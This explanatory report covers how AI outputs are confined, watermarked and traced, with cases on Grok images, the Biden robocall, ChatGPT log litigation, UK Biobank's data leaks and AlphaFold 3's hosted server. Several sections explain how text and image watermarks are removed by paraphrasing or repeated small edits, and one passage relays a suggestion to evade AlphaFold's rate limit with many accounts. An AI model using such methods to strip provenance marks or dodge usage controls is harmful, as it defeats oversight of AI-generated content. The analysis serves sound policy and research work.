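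Link-only sharing is less private than it sounds, because the audience can grow from one person to a whole school without the picture leaving the provider's servers. The images that stayed at their direct addresses after X deleted the posts could spread this way. The provider can still end everyone's access by deleting the file itself, which X apparently hadn't done.

Far fewer people see a privately generated image than a public one, but Grok's users could still save a picture and send it on, and one copy can be enough to do the full harm. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal under British law to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody else ever sees it.

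Ofcom's powers over AI-generated images depend largely on who can see them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images if users can share them with one another, but not if the chatbot makes them for one user without searching the internet. Pornography is a partial exception, because services that publish it must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it could investigate X for spreading them.

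Moving image generation out of public view also makes it harder to tell whether a restriction has worked. The number of images on X fell after 8 January, but some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders couldn't count what they made. A provider could let independent auditors inspect a sample of private outputs, but users who had done nothing wrong would lose some privacy.

X could also have limited the audience without hiding everything, by holding each edit of another user's photo as a private draft until the person who posted the photo approved it. Nearly all requests in replies came from someone other than that person, so most edits would have needed approval before appearing in the public thread. This would not have protected people whose photos somebody else had posted, and a user could still have saved the draft.

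## Tracing outputs that have left: provider records compared with watermarks

X could trace Grok's pictures easily because they were generated and posted on X. When a copy appears elsewhere, the provider needs a watermark or a match in its own records to trace it. Text is the hardest medium to watermark because it has no equivalent of the pixels in an image or the inaudible frequencies in audio that can hide a signal.

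### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), hid a signal in these choices. Their program adds three steps before each pick:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
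2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

The lists change at every step, so a reader sees no odd fondness for particular words. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the detector computes

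z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance, so a higher z means the surplus is less likely to have arisen by chance.

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a passage has 130, z is about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a threshold of z = 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If somebody rewords the passage and only 108 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked text in eight scores that high by chance, so the score is too weak to count as evidence of a watermark.

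Length makes up for some of the loss. If 54% of the tokens in a reworded 2,500-token document were still green, z would reach 4 again. The same degree of rewording can therefore hide a paragraph from detection but not a dissertation.

Watermarking also requires the model to have a real choice of tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where only one next token is right, so there is no way to embed a watermark. For the same reason, computer code and lightly proofread human writing carry little or no signal.

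Anthropic's Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The key and the last few words replace the random number that would have settled the choice between, say, "overcast" and "grey", so no tokens need a bonus. At each step, OpenAI's textGrain uses the key to select one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the model's original ones. OpenAI tested it in the 24 official languages of the EU. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. The samples were apparently unedited, so the detector missed many texts that nobody had tried to disguise. A false-positive rate of 1% is also high for a university, which would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

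### Removing the mark

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector found the green-list watermark in every text they generated with GPT-2, and in 57.2% of them after DIPPER had heavily reworded them. They paraphrased each text only once, but an attacker with access to the detector could keep trying versions until one passed.

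There is also a mathematical argument that no watermark can withstand this kind of attack. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a candidate output is still a good response to the original prompt;
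- make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The attacker changes the output a little, keeps the change if the quality holds, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random choice from all the good responses and barely depends on the marked text the attacker began with. A detector that still flagged it would also flag most good responses, including those that people wrote. The attacker can do this without the key and without knowing which watermark the provider uses. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, including the green-list method, and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

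Both assumptions get easier to meet as models improve, since a free model can judge the quality of a response and make the changes. But the theorem guarantees only that the response keeps its quality, not its content. That doesn't matter to a person who wants any convincing fake restaurant review, but someone with a fake video of a particular politician saying particular words has much less room for change. The theorem also doesn't rule out watermarks that are tedious to remove, which may be enough to catch a student who is short of time.

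Ordinary editing can also stop detectors from finding a watermark, at least in some media. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five outputs each of text, audio, images and video and edited each one in two ways. They had another model paraphrase and summarise the texts, and changed the speed of the audio or added noise. The detectors still found the mark in 19 of the 20 edited images and videos, but in only one of the 20 edited texts and audio clips. The sample is tiny, and the systems tested were openly available stand-ins for commercial ones, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

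Image watermarks are less reliable when someone is trying to remove them. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites attacks that erase up to 99% of the watermark signal by regenerating the content.

After Anthropic's announcement, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. Some customers may not need a tool to avoid the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older models may not reliably carry it when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

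### Searching the provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed record matching as a defence against their own attack. The provider stores every output its model produces. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider looks for the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An exact copy gets the top score. A reworded copy scores lower but usually keeps enough of the original's meaning and vocabulary for the provider to find a match.

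In a test on a store of 15 million generated passages, the threshold was set so that 1% of human texts matched by mistake. The search then found 97.3% of the reworded passages in a collection based on old books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. When it had only 20 tokens of text to match, it found fewer than a quarter.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes a later experiment in which five successive rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of record matching by 75%. It was unclear whether the texts kept their meaning, and if they didn't, it was arguably correct not to match them.

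The size of the store worries me more than paraphrasing does. When Krishna and colleagues increased the Wikipedia store from 1 million passages to 15 million, detection fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, because they held the rate of false matches at 1%. Suppose a provider instead keeps the threshold fixed, and each stored output independently has a chance q of falsely matching a given innocent text. The text then matches at least one of N stored outputs with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table uses q = 10^-10, or one in ten billion.

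| Stored outputs (N) | Chance that an innocent text matches something |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 9.5% |
| 10 billion | 63.2% |

Even if the chance of a text wrongly matching any one stored output were one in ten billion, searching a billion stored outputs would implicate nearly one innocent writer in ten. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can produce a billion answers in a day or so. A watermark detector avoids this problem because its chance of wrongly flagging a text doesn't depend on how much else the model has written.

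False matches would also affect some writers more than others. An apology for a late delivery resembles thousands of stored outputs, while a memoir of a particular Welsh farm probably resembles none. The provider can reduce the risk by searching fewer outputs. If the billion outputs cover a year and an investigator knows the week the text was generated, searching only that week cuts the chance of a false match from 9.5% to about 0.2%.

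Online platforms have long matched images in a similar way. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the examples of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for finding known child abuse images, and the copy detection that Meta used against Covid misinformation. Those systems compare new uploads with a list of known harmful items. A generator's records also include every harmless image it has made, so a search has many more chances to return a wrong match.

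### Tracing a fake call from President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice dismissed the primary as "a bunch of malarkey" and told them to save their vote for November. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed a recording and concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs' voice generator. On 26 January Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

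Pindrop first traced the voice to ElevenLabs's software by comparing the recording with speech from many generators. ElevenLabs then had to find the account, which only it could do. It doesn't appear to have explained how it did this. If it had stored the text that customers typed, the search would have been easy, because very few of them can have asked for a message combining "malarkey" with New Hampshire's primary. A bad phone line could easily damage a watermark in the audio, but it wouldn't prevent a search of stored text.

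The account holder isn't always the person behind the plan. Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News the following month that he had made the recording in under 20 minutes for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer admitted arranging the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. ElevenLabs' records could identify its customer, but the link to Kramer came from another source.

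The suspension also came three days after the primary. That was fast for an investigation but too late to help a voter who had stayed home, so the case is better evidence that tracing supports accountability than that it prevents harm. If Carpenter had used an open-weight voice model on his own computer, no provider would have had an account to suspend.

A watermark could in principle identify a customer too. Fernandez notes that film studios mark each copy of a film differently so they can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it, and that a mark in a cinema's sound or picture can even reveal the seat from which somebody filmed. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to include any information about the user in their text watermarks, so each company would still need its records to link a marked text to an account.

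### Forged evidence and outside checks

| | Watermark | Provider records |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies | rewording weakens it quickly; images and video survive ordinary edits better | usually survive one rewording but not several |
| Forged evidence | somebody can imitate the mark on human work | somebody can get a human text into the store |
| Detection by outsiders | possible if the provider shares a detector | only through the provider |
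| Privacy | no need to store conversations | the provider must keep what its model told everyone |
| Open-weight models | users can switch it off or train it away | nobody keeps any |

The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found a trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting removal. For example, nobody can forge signed metadata, but anyone can strip it off. A watermark is harder to remove, but Germani and Spitale warn that somebody could forge one to discredit a genuine document. They also point out that people who get used to marks may take a missing one as proof that a human made something.

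Provider records can be manipulated to make human writing look AI-generated. Someone who wanted to frame a journalist could paste the journalist's unpublished article into a chatbot and ask it to repeat the text word for word. The provider would then store the article as an output, and a later search would find an exact match. The provider could detect the trick by checking the prompt, but only if it had kept the prompt as well. Watermarking resists this trick because the signal depends on the model's choice of words, and a model copying a text exactly has no choices to make.

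A watermark is of little use to outsiders if they can't test for it. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine whether Claude's text was watermarked without having Anthropic's key. The test had the model write a number and then choose one of four words, such as plums, limes, dates or kiwis. Many watermarks would make the model consistently favour certain fruits depending on the digits just before the choice.

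Ten initial set-ups detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked. In a redesigned test, the digits did influence the fruit, but not in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. This broke a rule that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result was officially inconclusive. An open-weight model with no watermark also showed an equally large effect. After Anthropic watermarked the two comparison models, one of them developed the same pattern, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Still, even a specialist who had been told that the model was watermarked couldn't confirm it by experiment, so a journalist couldn't expect to do so from a single article.

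Giving everybody a detector would solve that problem but create others. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an influencer could keep editing an AI-written post until the detector no longer recognised it. An employer could scan internal documents that it had no legitimate reason to test. Anyone could run a stranger's public posts through the detector to learn when that person relies on AI. The paper proposes detection keys that work only on certain subjects, so that a conference could give each area chair a key for papers in their area. This would limit the damage from a stolen key, but a chair could still misuse one within the permitted subject.

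### The court fight over ChatGPT's logs

Keeping records takes little storage. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing all of ChatGPT's answers would take about 5 terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk. The larger drawback is that other people can demand to see the records.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, and worried that relevant conversations were disappearing. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until 26 September. By then,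 OpenAI was still storing, in a separate system, chats that people uninvolved in the lawsuit had deleted months earlier.

The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers in enough detail that an acquaintance could still recognise them with their names removed.

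A company that keeps every output to trace abuse also creates an archive that others can obtain through a court order. This happened to Udio on a smaller scale when the court ordered it to give Sony a sample of its logs. Providers could limit this risk by storing fingerprints instead of full outputs, or by deleting records after a few months. A short retention period would have been enough for ElevenLabs, which found the robocall account in less than a week, but it would not help a university that starts to doubt a thesis two years after awarding the degree.

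### Whether the law accepts confinement instead of marks

Companies had little commercial reason to mark text before the law required it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year but not released. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT's text on 5 October 2026, and only in the EU, though API customers elsewhere can switch the mark on. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit marking by region.

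Both companies were responding to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark their systems' outputs in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The provision covers audio, images, video and text. It has no general exemption for outputs that users cannot download, so a music generator that keeps every song on its own website must still mark them.

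The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes only narrow allowances for confinement. It lets makers of closed educational products use a single mark, and it relaxes the rule that providers must normally offer the public a free detector. A provider may restrict the detector to the people who will see the content if their number is limited and effective safeguards stop the content from spreading further. An engineering firm's internal design tool might qualify, but a music service with a million subscribers almost certainly would not, because any subscriber could record the music with a phone.

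Experts reduced the role of provider records as they drafted the code. Under an earlier draft, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, providers could have relied on fingerprints or logs where marks were unreliable, as in text. In the final version, neither is sufficient alone. Free-form text needs a watermark once it exceeds 200 tokens, the length in the green-list example above, even though the drafters accepted that detection would be less reliable for such text.

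The code also requires a signatory that keeps records to limit them to outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. Such records could show that a particular model wrote a threatening letter, but not who asked for it. Europe's rules are meant to tell people that something is AI-generated, not to identify the customer who generated it, as ElevenLabs had to do.

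Companies don't have to follow the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and everyone else must show the national authorities that their own measures are adequate. A provider could argue that confinement and good records together meet the law's purpose, but that would be hard to defend because Article 50(2) requires a mark in the output itself.

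By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool in turn, according to IPTC. Providers will have to adopt a shared standard for directing queries or put a public marker in the content that shows which detector to use. Access to text detectors will probably stay limited for a while. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions, and Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

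China's rules deal more directly with outputs that leave the platform. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. If a service lets users download, copy or export content that needs a visible label, the provider must make sure the exported file has one. The provider may supply a version without the visible label if a user asks for it and the provider's terms make the user responsible for labelling. It must then keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. These records replace the visible label but not the hidden one. The government can use them to find out who received a video without a visible label, but people watching the video aren't warned that it is AI-generated.

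California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the state moved the date to match the EU's. It covers images, video and audio but not text. According to Zhao and colleagues, providers must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems generate and publish a free tool that can detect it. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody has defined "extraordinarily difficult". Providers that block downloads must still comply. The act applies only to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users, so some small controlled platforms may be exempt.

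## UK Biobank: checking what researchers take out of a secure environment

Suno limits how many songs leave its service but doesn't inspect them first. Health researchers often work under a stricter arrangement, in which they analyse confidential records on a secure platform and somebody checks each result before it leaves. The records are medical histories, not AI outputs, but the difficulty is similar because users need to work with material they may not take away, and the results they may take away are made from it.

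UK Biobank is a British charity that holds questionnaires, body measurements, genome sequences and hospital diagnoses for 500,000 volunteers it recruited between 2006 and 2010. Academic and commercial researchers around the world can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. In April 2026 people offered some of these records for sale on a Chinese consumer website, and the charity then published a 55-page investigation. As a result, more is known about what got out of UK Biobank than about leaks from Udio or Suno.

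### The Five Safes

British organisations that hold confidential data usually describe their protections in terms of the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a four-part version from the Office for National Statistics in 2003:

- Safe data: the records contain no names, addresses or other direct identifiers.
- Safe projects: researchers may use the data only for an approved purpose.
- Safe people: the data holder vets and often trains the researchers.
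- Safe settings: researchers work where copying is difficult and the data holder can see what they do.
- Safe outputs: someone checks that the results don't reveal anything about an individual before they leave.

Each protection is meant to cover weaknesses in the others. Removing names is not enough, for example, because someone who knows a neighbour's age, operations and rough treatment dates may be able to pick out that neighbour's record.

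UK Biobank interpreted "safe settings" and "safe outputs" loosely. According to UK Biobank (2026), whose oversight committee carried out the investigation, "safe settings" meant a contract that obliged researchers to keep the data secure, and "safe outputs" meant that staff reviewed researchers' publications. By the time a paper is published, the files behind it have usually been on somebody's computer for months. In March 2026, before anyone reported the sale listings, the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment, the usual name for a secure platform of this kind, "seemingly without output checking".

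### One result, from analysis to release

Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of NHS patients, does check outputs. Suppose a researcher there is studying a rare kidney disease.

1. The researcher logs in to a virtual computer inside the secure environment. They can paste text in but can't copy it out, and they can't reach most of the internet.
2. The analysis produces a table of patients by age group and mutation. The researcher fills in a form asking to export it.
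3. The company's Airlock team checks that the table fits the approved project and that nobody could use it to identify a patient.
4. If the team refuses, it explains how to rework the table, perhaps by merging two age groups.
5. If the team approves, the researcher can open the file outside.

Genomics England's *Understanding Airlock rules for data export* lists statistical tables, graphs and scripts among what researchers may export. They may not export participant IDs or raw data, and they may export individual-level data only in rare cases. The team still judges each request individually, according to the *Airlock rules*.

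UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* lets researchers download only summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs. But until the platform closed in April 2026, nobody looked at the files before researchers downloaded them.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English GP records, is stricter than either. Its users write their analysis code on made-up data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code on the real records and returns only summary results, which trained staff check before release. Users never see individual records, so they can't re-record them. A UK Biobank user, by contrast, can open a table of participants and photograph the screen. Copying the whole database this way would be slow, since at 50 rows a screen it would take 10,000 photographs for each set of columns, but a thief who can recognise one person's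 record could copy it quickly. The drawback of OpenSAFELY's design is that researchers can't look through the real data for oddities, which would be a serious obstacle for anybody working on brain scans.

### How two harmless tables can expose one person

Suppose a researcher asks to release a table showing that 34 patients in a region have a certain condition. A month later, a colleague asks to release a similar table that leaves out one small clinic because its data arrived late.

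| | All clinics | Without the small clinic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 34 | 33 | 1 |
| Of these, patients taking antidepressants | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Anyone who has both tables can subtract one from the other and find that the clinic has exactly one patient with the condition, and that this patient takes antidepressants. A receptionist or neighbour who already knew who had the condition would then learn something about the patient's mental health.

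The usual safeguard is a minimum count. Genomics England, for instance, masks counts of patients below five. That would stop the researcher from releasing a table for the small clinic alone, because it would contain a 1. It doesn't stop the subtraction, because the rule applies to each table separately and the smallest number in either is 11.

Rounding works better. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish results to mask very small numbers or round to a multiple of at least five. Both 34 and 33 become 35, so the difference disappears. If the true counts were 33 and 32, they would become 35 and 30, but a reader could conclude only that the clinic had between one and nine patients with the condition. Researchers must also calculate totals from the rounded figures, because an exact total could let a reader work out the original counts. Rounding makes the figures less accurate, which matters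 most in the study of rare diseases, where the difference between six patients and eight may be the finding.

Without rounding, a checker would have to compare each new table with every earlier one that covers some of the same patients. A hundred released tables make 4,950 pairs, and some disclosures only appear when someone combines three or more tables. The earlier tables may come from a different project or a paper published years ago. These disclosures can happen without anyone meaning harm, so vetting the researchers doesn't help.

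### Trained models as exports

Researchers increasingly want to take out models they have trained on the records, such as one that predicts heart attacks. Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions fit the data. A large model can fit unusual patients individually, which means it has memorised something about them.

A checker can spot a count of 1 in a table, but reading a neural network's file won't show whether the model has memorised a patient. The file may contain millions of numbers, none of which is a patient's measurement. The checker would have to attack the model to find out what it reveals. One method is to supply part of a record and see whether the model completes the rest correctly. Another is to test whether the model is unusually confident about a particular person, which suggests that their record was in the training data. If everyone in that data had HIV, knowing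 that the person was included reveals their diagnosis. Security researchers have got language models to repeat names and phone numbers from their training data word for word. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe to release, because somebody may find a better attack after the model has left the secure environment.

UK Biobank's oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and asked for a faster review of the risk. Other data holders have already set rules, and they disagree:

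- Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* bans the export of trained models. Researchers may train a model on some patients, apply it to others inside the environment and export suitable results.
- UK LLC (2025), which links data from long-running population studies, lets researchers ask to bring AI models in but not, at present, take them out.
- The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee considers requests to export models. HIC's *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE* warns that they may take significantly longer than the one to three days it needs for a simple table.

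A ban is the safest of these options while nobody has a reliable test, but it keeps a model that predicts heart attacks well from hospitals that could use it. Data holders could offer such a model as a hosted service, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, though attackers can query a hosted model too.

### Copies from before the platform

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and sent them the data as downloads, which was normal at the time. Researchers promised to keep the data secure, not to share it and to delete it when their project ended, usually after three years. In September 2021 the charity launched a hosted platform for all its researchers, mainly because the genome sequences were too large to send out. Everything else remained available for download until mid-2024, when the charity began requiring nearly all researchers to work on the platform.

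Researchers who worked on images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions. It also considers exemptions for projects that would cost too much to run in the cloud or need more computing power than the platform has. About 200 institutions had valid exemptions in June 2026, typically lasting until the end of the year.

Records can therefore be outside UK Biobank's control for two different reasons, and the UK Biobank investigation has much better figures for one than the other.

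| | Downloads under the old rules | Exports from the platform since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Did UK Biobank permit it? | yes, until the project ended | only for summary results |
| Known scale | more than 4,000 projects | three sale listings; no total |
| Still outstanding | about 1,200 projects had yet to finish in April 2026; about 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion | UK Biobank is still going through the platform's logs |
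| Main remedy | confirm deletion and audit some of it | check every file before it leaves |

Disabling the download button in 2024 did not remove the copies in the middle column. The charity has to ask institutions to delete them, and an institution that says it has deleted a file may have forgotten a backup. The contract allows audits, but in June 2026 the committee was still recommending that the charity carry them out.

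These old copies also leak by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have posted participants' data along with it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* mentions a March 2026 investigation that found dozens of these leaks. Moving researchers to the platform doesn't prevent theft, but it should prevent most of these accidents, because researchers can't mistakenly upload data they don't have on their own computers.

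### The sale listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank by email that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer participants' records. One described diagnoses and other data for all 500,000 participants.

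UK Biobank believes that all three datasets came from its platform. In August 2024 it had marked every file of participants' data there as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed their results. Anyone who opened a table of participants, altered it and saved it as a new file could therefore download the new file. Training and a contract forbade this, but no software prevented it. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

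In two of the cases, the hospitals said that the person responsible was not registered with UK Biobank. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank's background checks had covered the account holders, so they gave no protection against this. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that oversight must continue after a data holder grants access, with institutions answerable for what later happens to the data. The borrowed logins support this argument, because a hospital is better placed than UK Biobank to notice who is using its computers.

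Tracing worked fairly well. Participants seem to have different code numbers in each project's copy of the data, so UK Biobank could identify a project from a seller's screenshot, though not the person who took the data. But in the remaining case the screenshot pointed to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, while the dataset behind the listing matched a project at a hospital in Shanghai. In June UK Biobank still had no clear explanation. It had banned the Beijing hospital and its partner but said it might reconsider.

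The charity also believes that nobody bought the data from these listings, but the evidence for this is thin. A contractor for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected with listings on the site, one of which contained participants' records. The Beijing hospital had apparently obtained a dataset from a seller too. If two parties could get data by asking, others may have done so before 14 April. UK Biobank can't say how long the listings had been up, because its own monitoring had missed all of them.

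Early reports also exaggerated what was for sale. The investigation found tables of health data, not the genome sequences The Next Web had reported, and UK Biobank has never allowed downloads of whole genomes.

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* called the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The criticism has some force. All five members of the committee already sat on UK Biobank's board or one of its committees, and the secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives they interviewed. They did appoint an outside risk expert, and they acknowledged that they had relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which they could rarely verify.

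UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's help. This is limited evidence that no one was harmed, since anyone who secretly identified a participant would be unlikely to report it. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 participants whom the charity could contact had asked to withdraw.

### Closing the platform

The UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* on 23 April announced that UK Biobank had paused access at ministers' request until it had a technical way to prevent such downloads. The charity cut off every researcher that morning and stopped computations still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers, telling them to expect the platform back in early May.

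The platform was closed for far longer. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and funding milestones they might miss. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins, the charity's chief executive, announced a phased return from September and extended every project by six months, but there was no sign of the return by mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform secure, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", so access was apparently returning, or about to return, in early December.

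Collins told researchers that when the platform reopened, they would at first be unable to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The investigation's detailed timetable puts the AI-based part of that system later, between April and June. UK Biobank also promises, in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, to prevent uploads from untrusted sources, presumably because someone could upload software that helps to smuggle data out.

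UK Biobank already knew that it needed such a system. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put participants' GP records on the platform until it could check outputs, but it kept offering hospital diagnoses there without a check. Since the incident, government policy has also moved towards such controls. In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how government-funded holders of genomic data should give access to it. HRA, which oversees health research in England, describes the approach in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) as one of secure environments and the Five Safes.

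### How many results people can check

UK Biobank had put off manual checking because it estimated that the work would need more than 80 full-time staff. If each works 220 days of seven and a half hours, 80 people have 132,000 hours a year, or about 4.6 hours for each of the 28,582 researchers the charity emailed in April. If a file takes half an hour to check, each researcher could export about nine files a year. That is enough for the tables in a paper or two, but not for viewing every intermediate result on a laptop.

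AI systems can produce results much faster than this. An AI agent that made one table a minute would make 1,440 a day, while a checker who spent half an hour on each would get through 15. Keeping up with that agent would take 96 checkers working seven days a week.

But most of those tables never need to leave the platform. A researcher can let an agent produce thousands there and then ask to export only the six that belong in the paper. Human checkers can therefore keep up with very fast generation, as long as users want to export only a small summary of the work. Human checking would be much harder to apply to a music or code generator, whose users want the whole product.

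UK Biobank hopes that software will do most of the checking. The oversight committee was too optimistic when it wrote that an incident like April's "should no longer be possible" once any checking system was in place. Suppose researchers submit 264,000 files a year, the number that 80 people could check, and one in a thousand contains participants' records, usually by mistake. If the system has an independent 1% chance of missing each of those 264 files, the chance that at least one gets out during the year is about 93%. A single file can hold diagnoses for half a million people, so even one miss could be serious.

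Deliberate theft would still become much harder. The people behind the April listings apparently only had to alter a table and save it under another name, and even a crude check for tables with half a million rows would catch that. A more careful thief could split the records into small files or disguise them as ordinary results. Software may be easier to fool than an experienced checker, because a thief who finds a format that gets through can keep using it. Having people inspect a random sample of the files the software approves would make this riskier, and would need far fewer than 80 staff.

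## AlphaFold 3: a hosted biology model and the demand to release it

UK Biobank keeps researchers on its platform because its records are confidential, whereas Google DeepMind kept AlphaFold 3 on its own platform for six months in 2024 because it didn't want to give the model away. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules and how they fit together, which is valuable for drug design because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. DeepMind published the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it had spun off.

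Anyone could download AlphaFold 2, the previous version, and other scientists had built tools on it. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) provided only pseudocode, a description of the program's steps that a computer can't run. Everyone outside the two companies had to use the model through a free website called AlphaFold Server.

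### What users of the server could do

A user logs in with a Google account and enters the sequence of each protein, which is the string of letters that stands for its amino acids. They can add DNA, RNA and some other molecules. The server returns five predicted structures, with estimates of how reliable they are, and the user can download them. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, lists the main limits:

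- Each user can run 30 jobs a day. At launch the limit was ten.
- A job can contain up to 5,000 tokens. Each amino acid counts as one token, and so does each atom of a small molecule.
- Small molecules must come from a fixed list of biologically common ones. Users can't enter a compound they have just invented, which is what a drug designer most wants to test.
- Only individuals and non-commercial organisations may use the server, and not for commercial work.

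The daily limit rules out large searches on a single account. A biologist who wanted to test one protein against each of the roughly 20,000 human proteins would have needed five and a half years at ten jobs a day, and would still need 22 months at 30. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) suggested getting round the limit by having students each use their own account. A dozen students running 20 jobs a day each could run about 7,000 a month.

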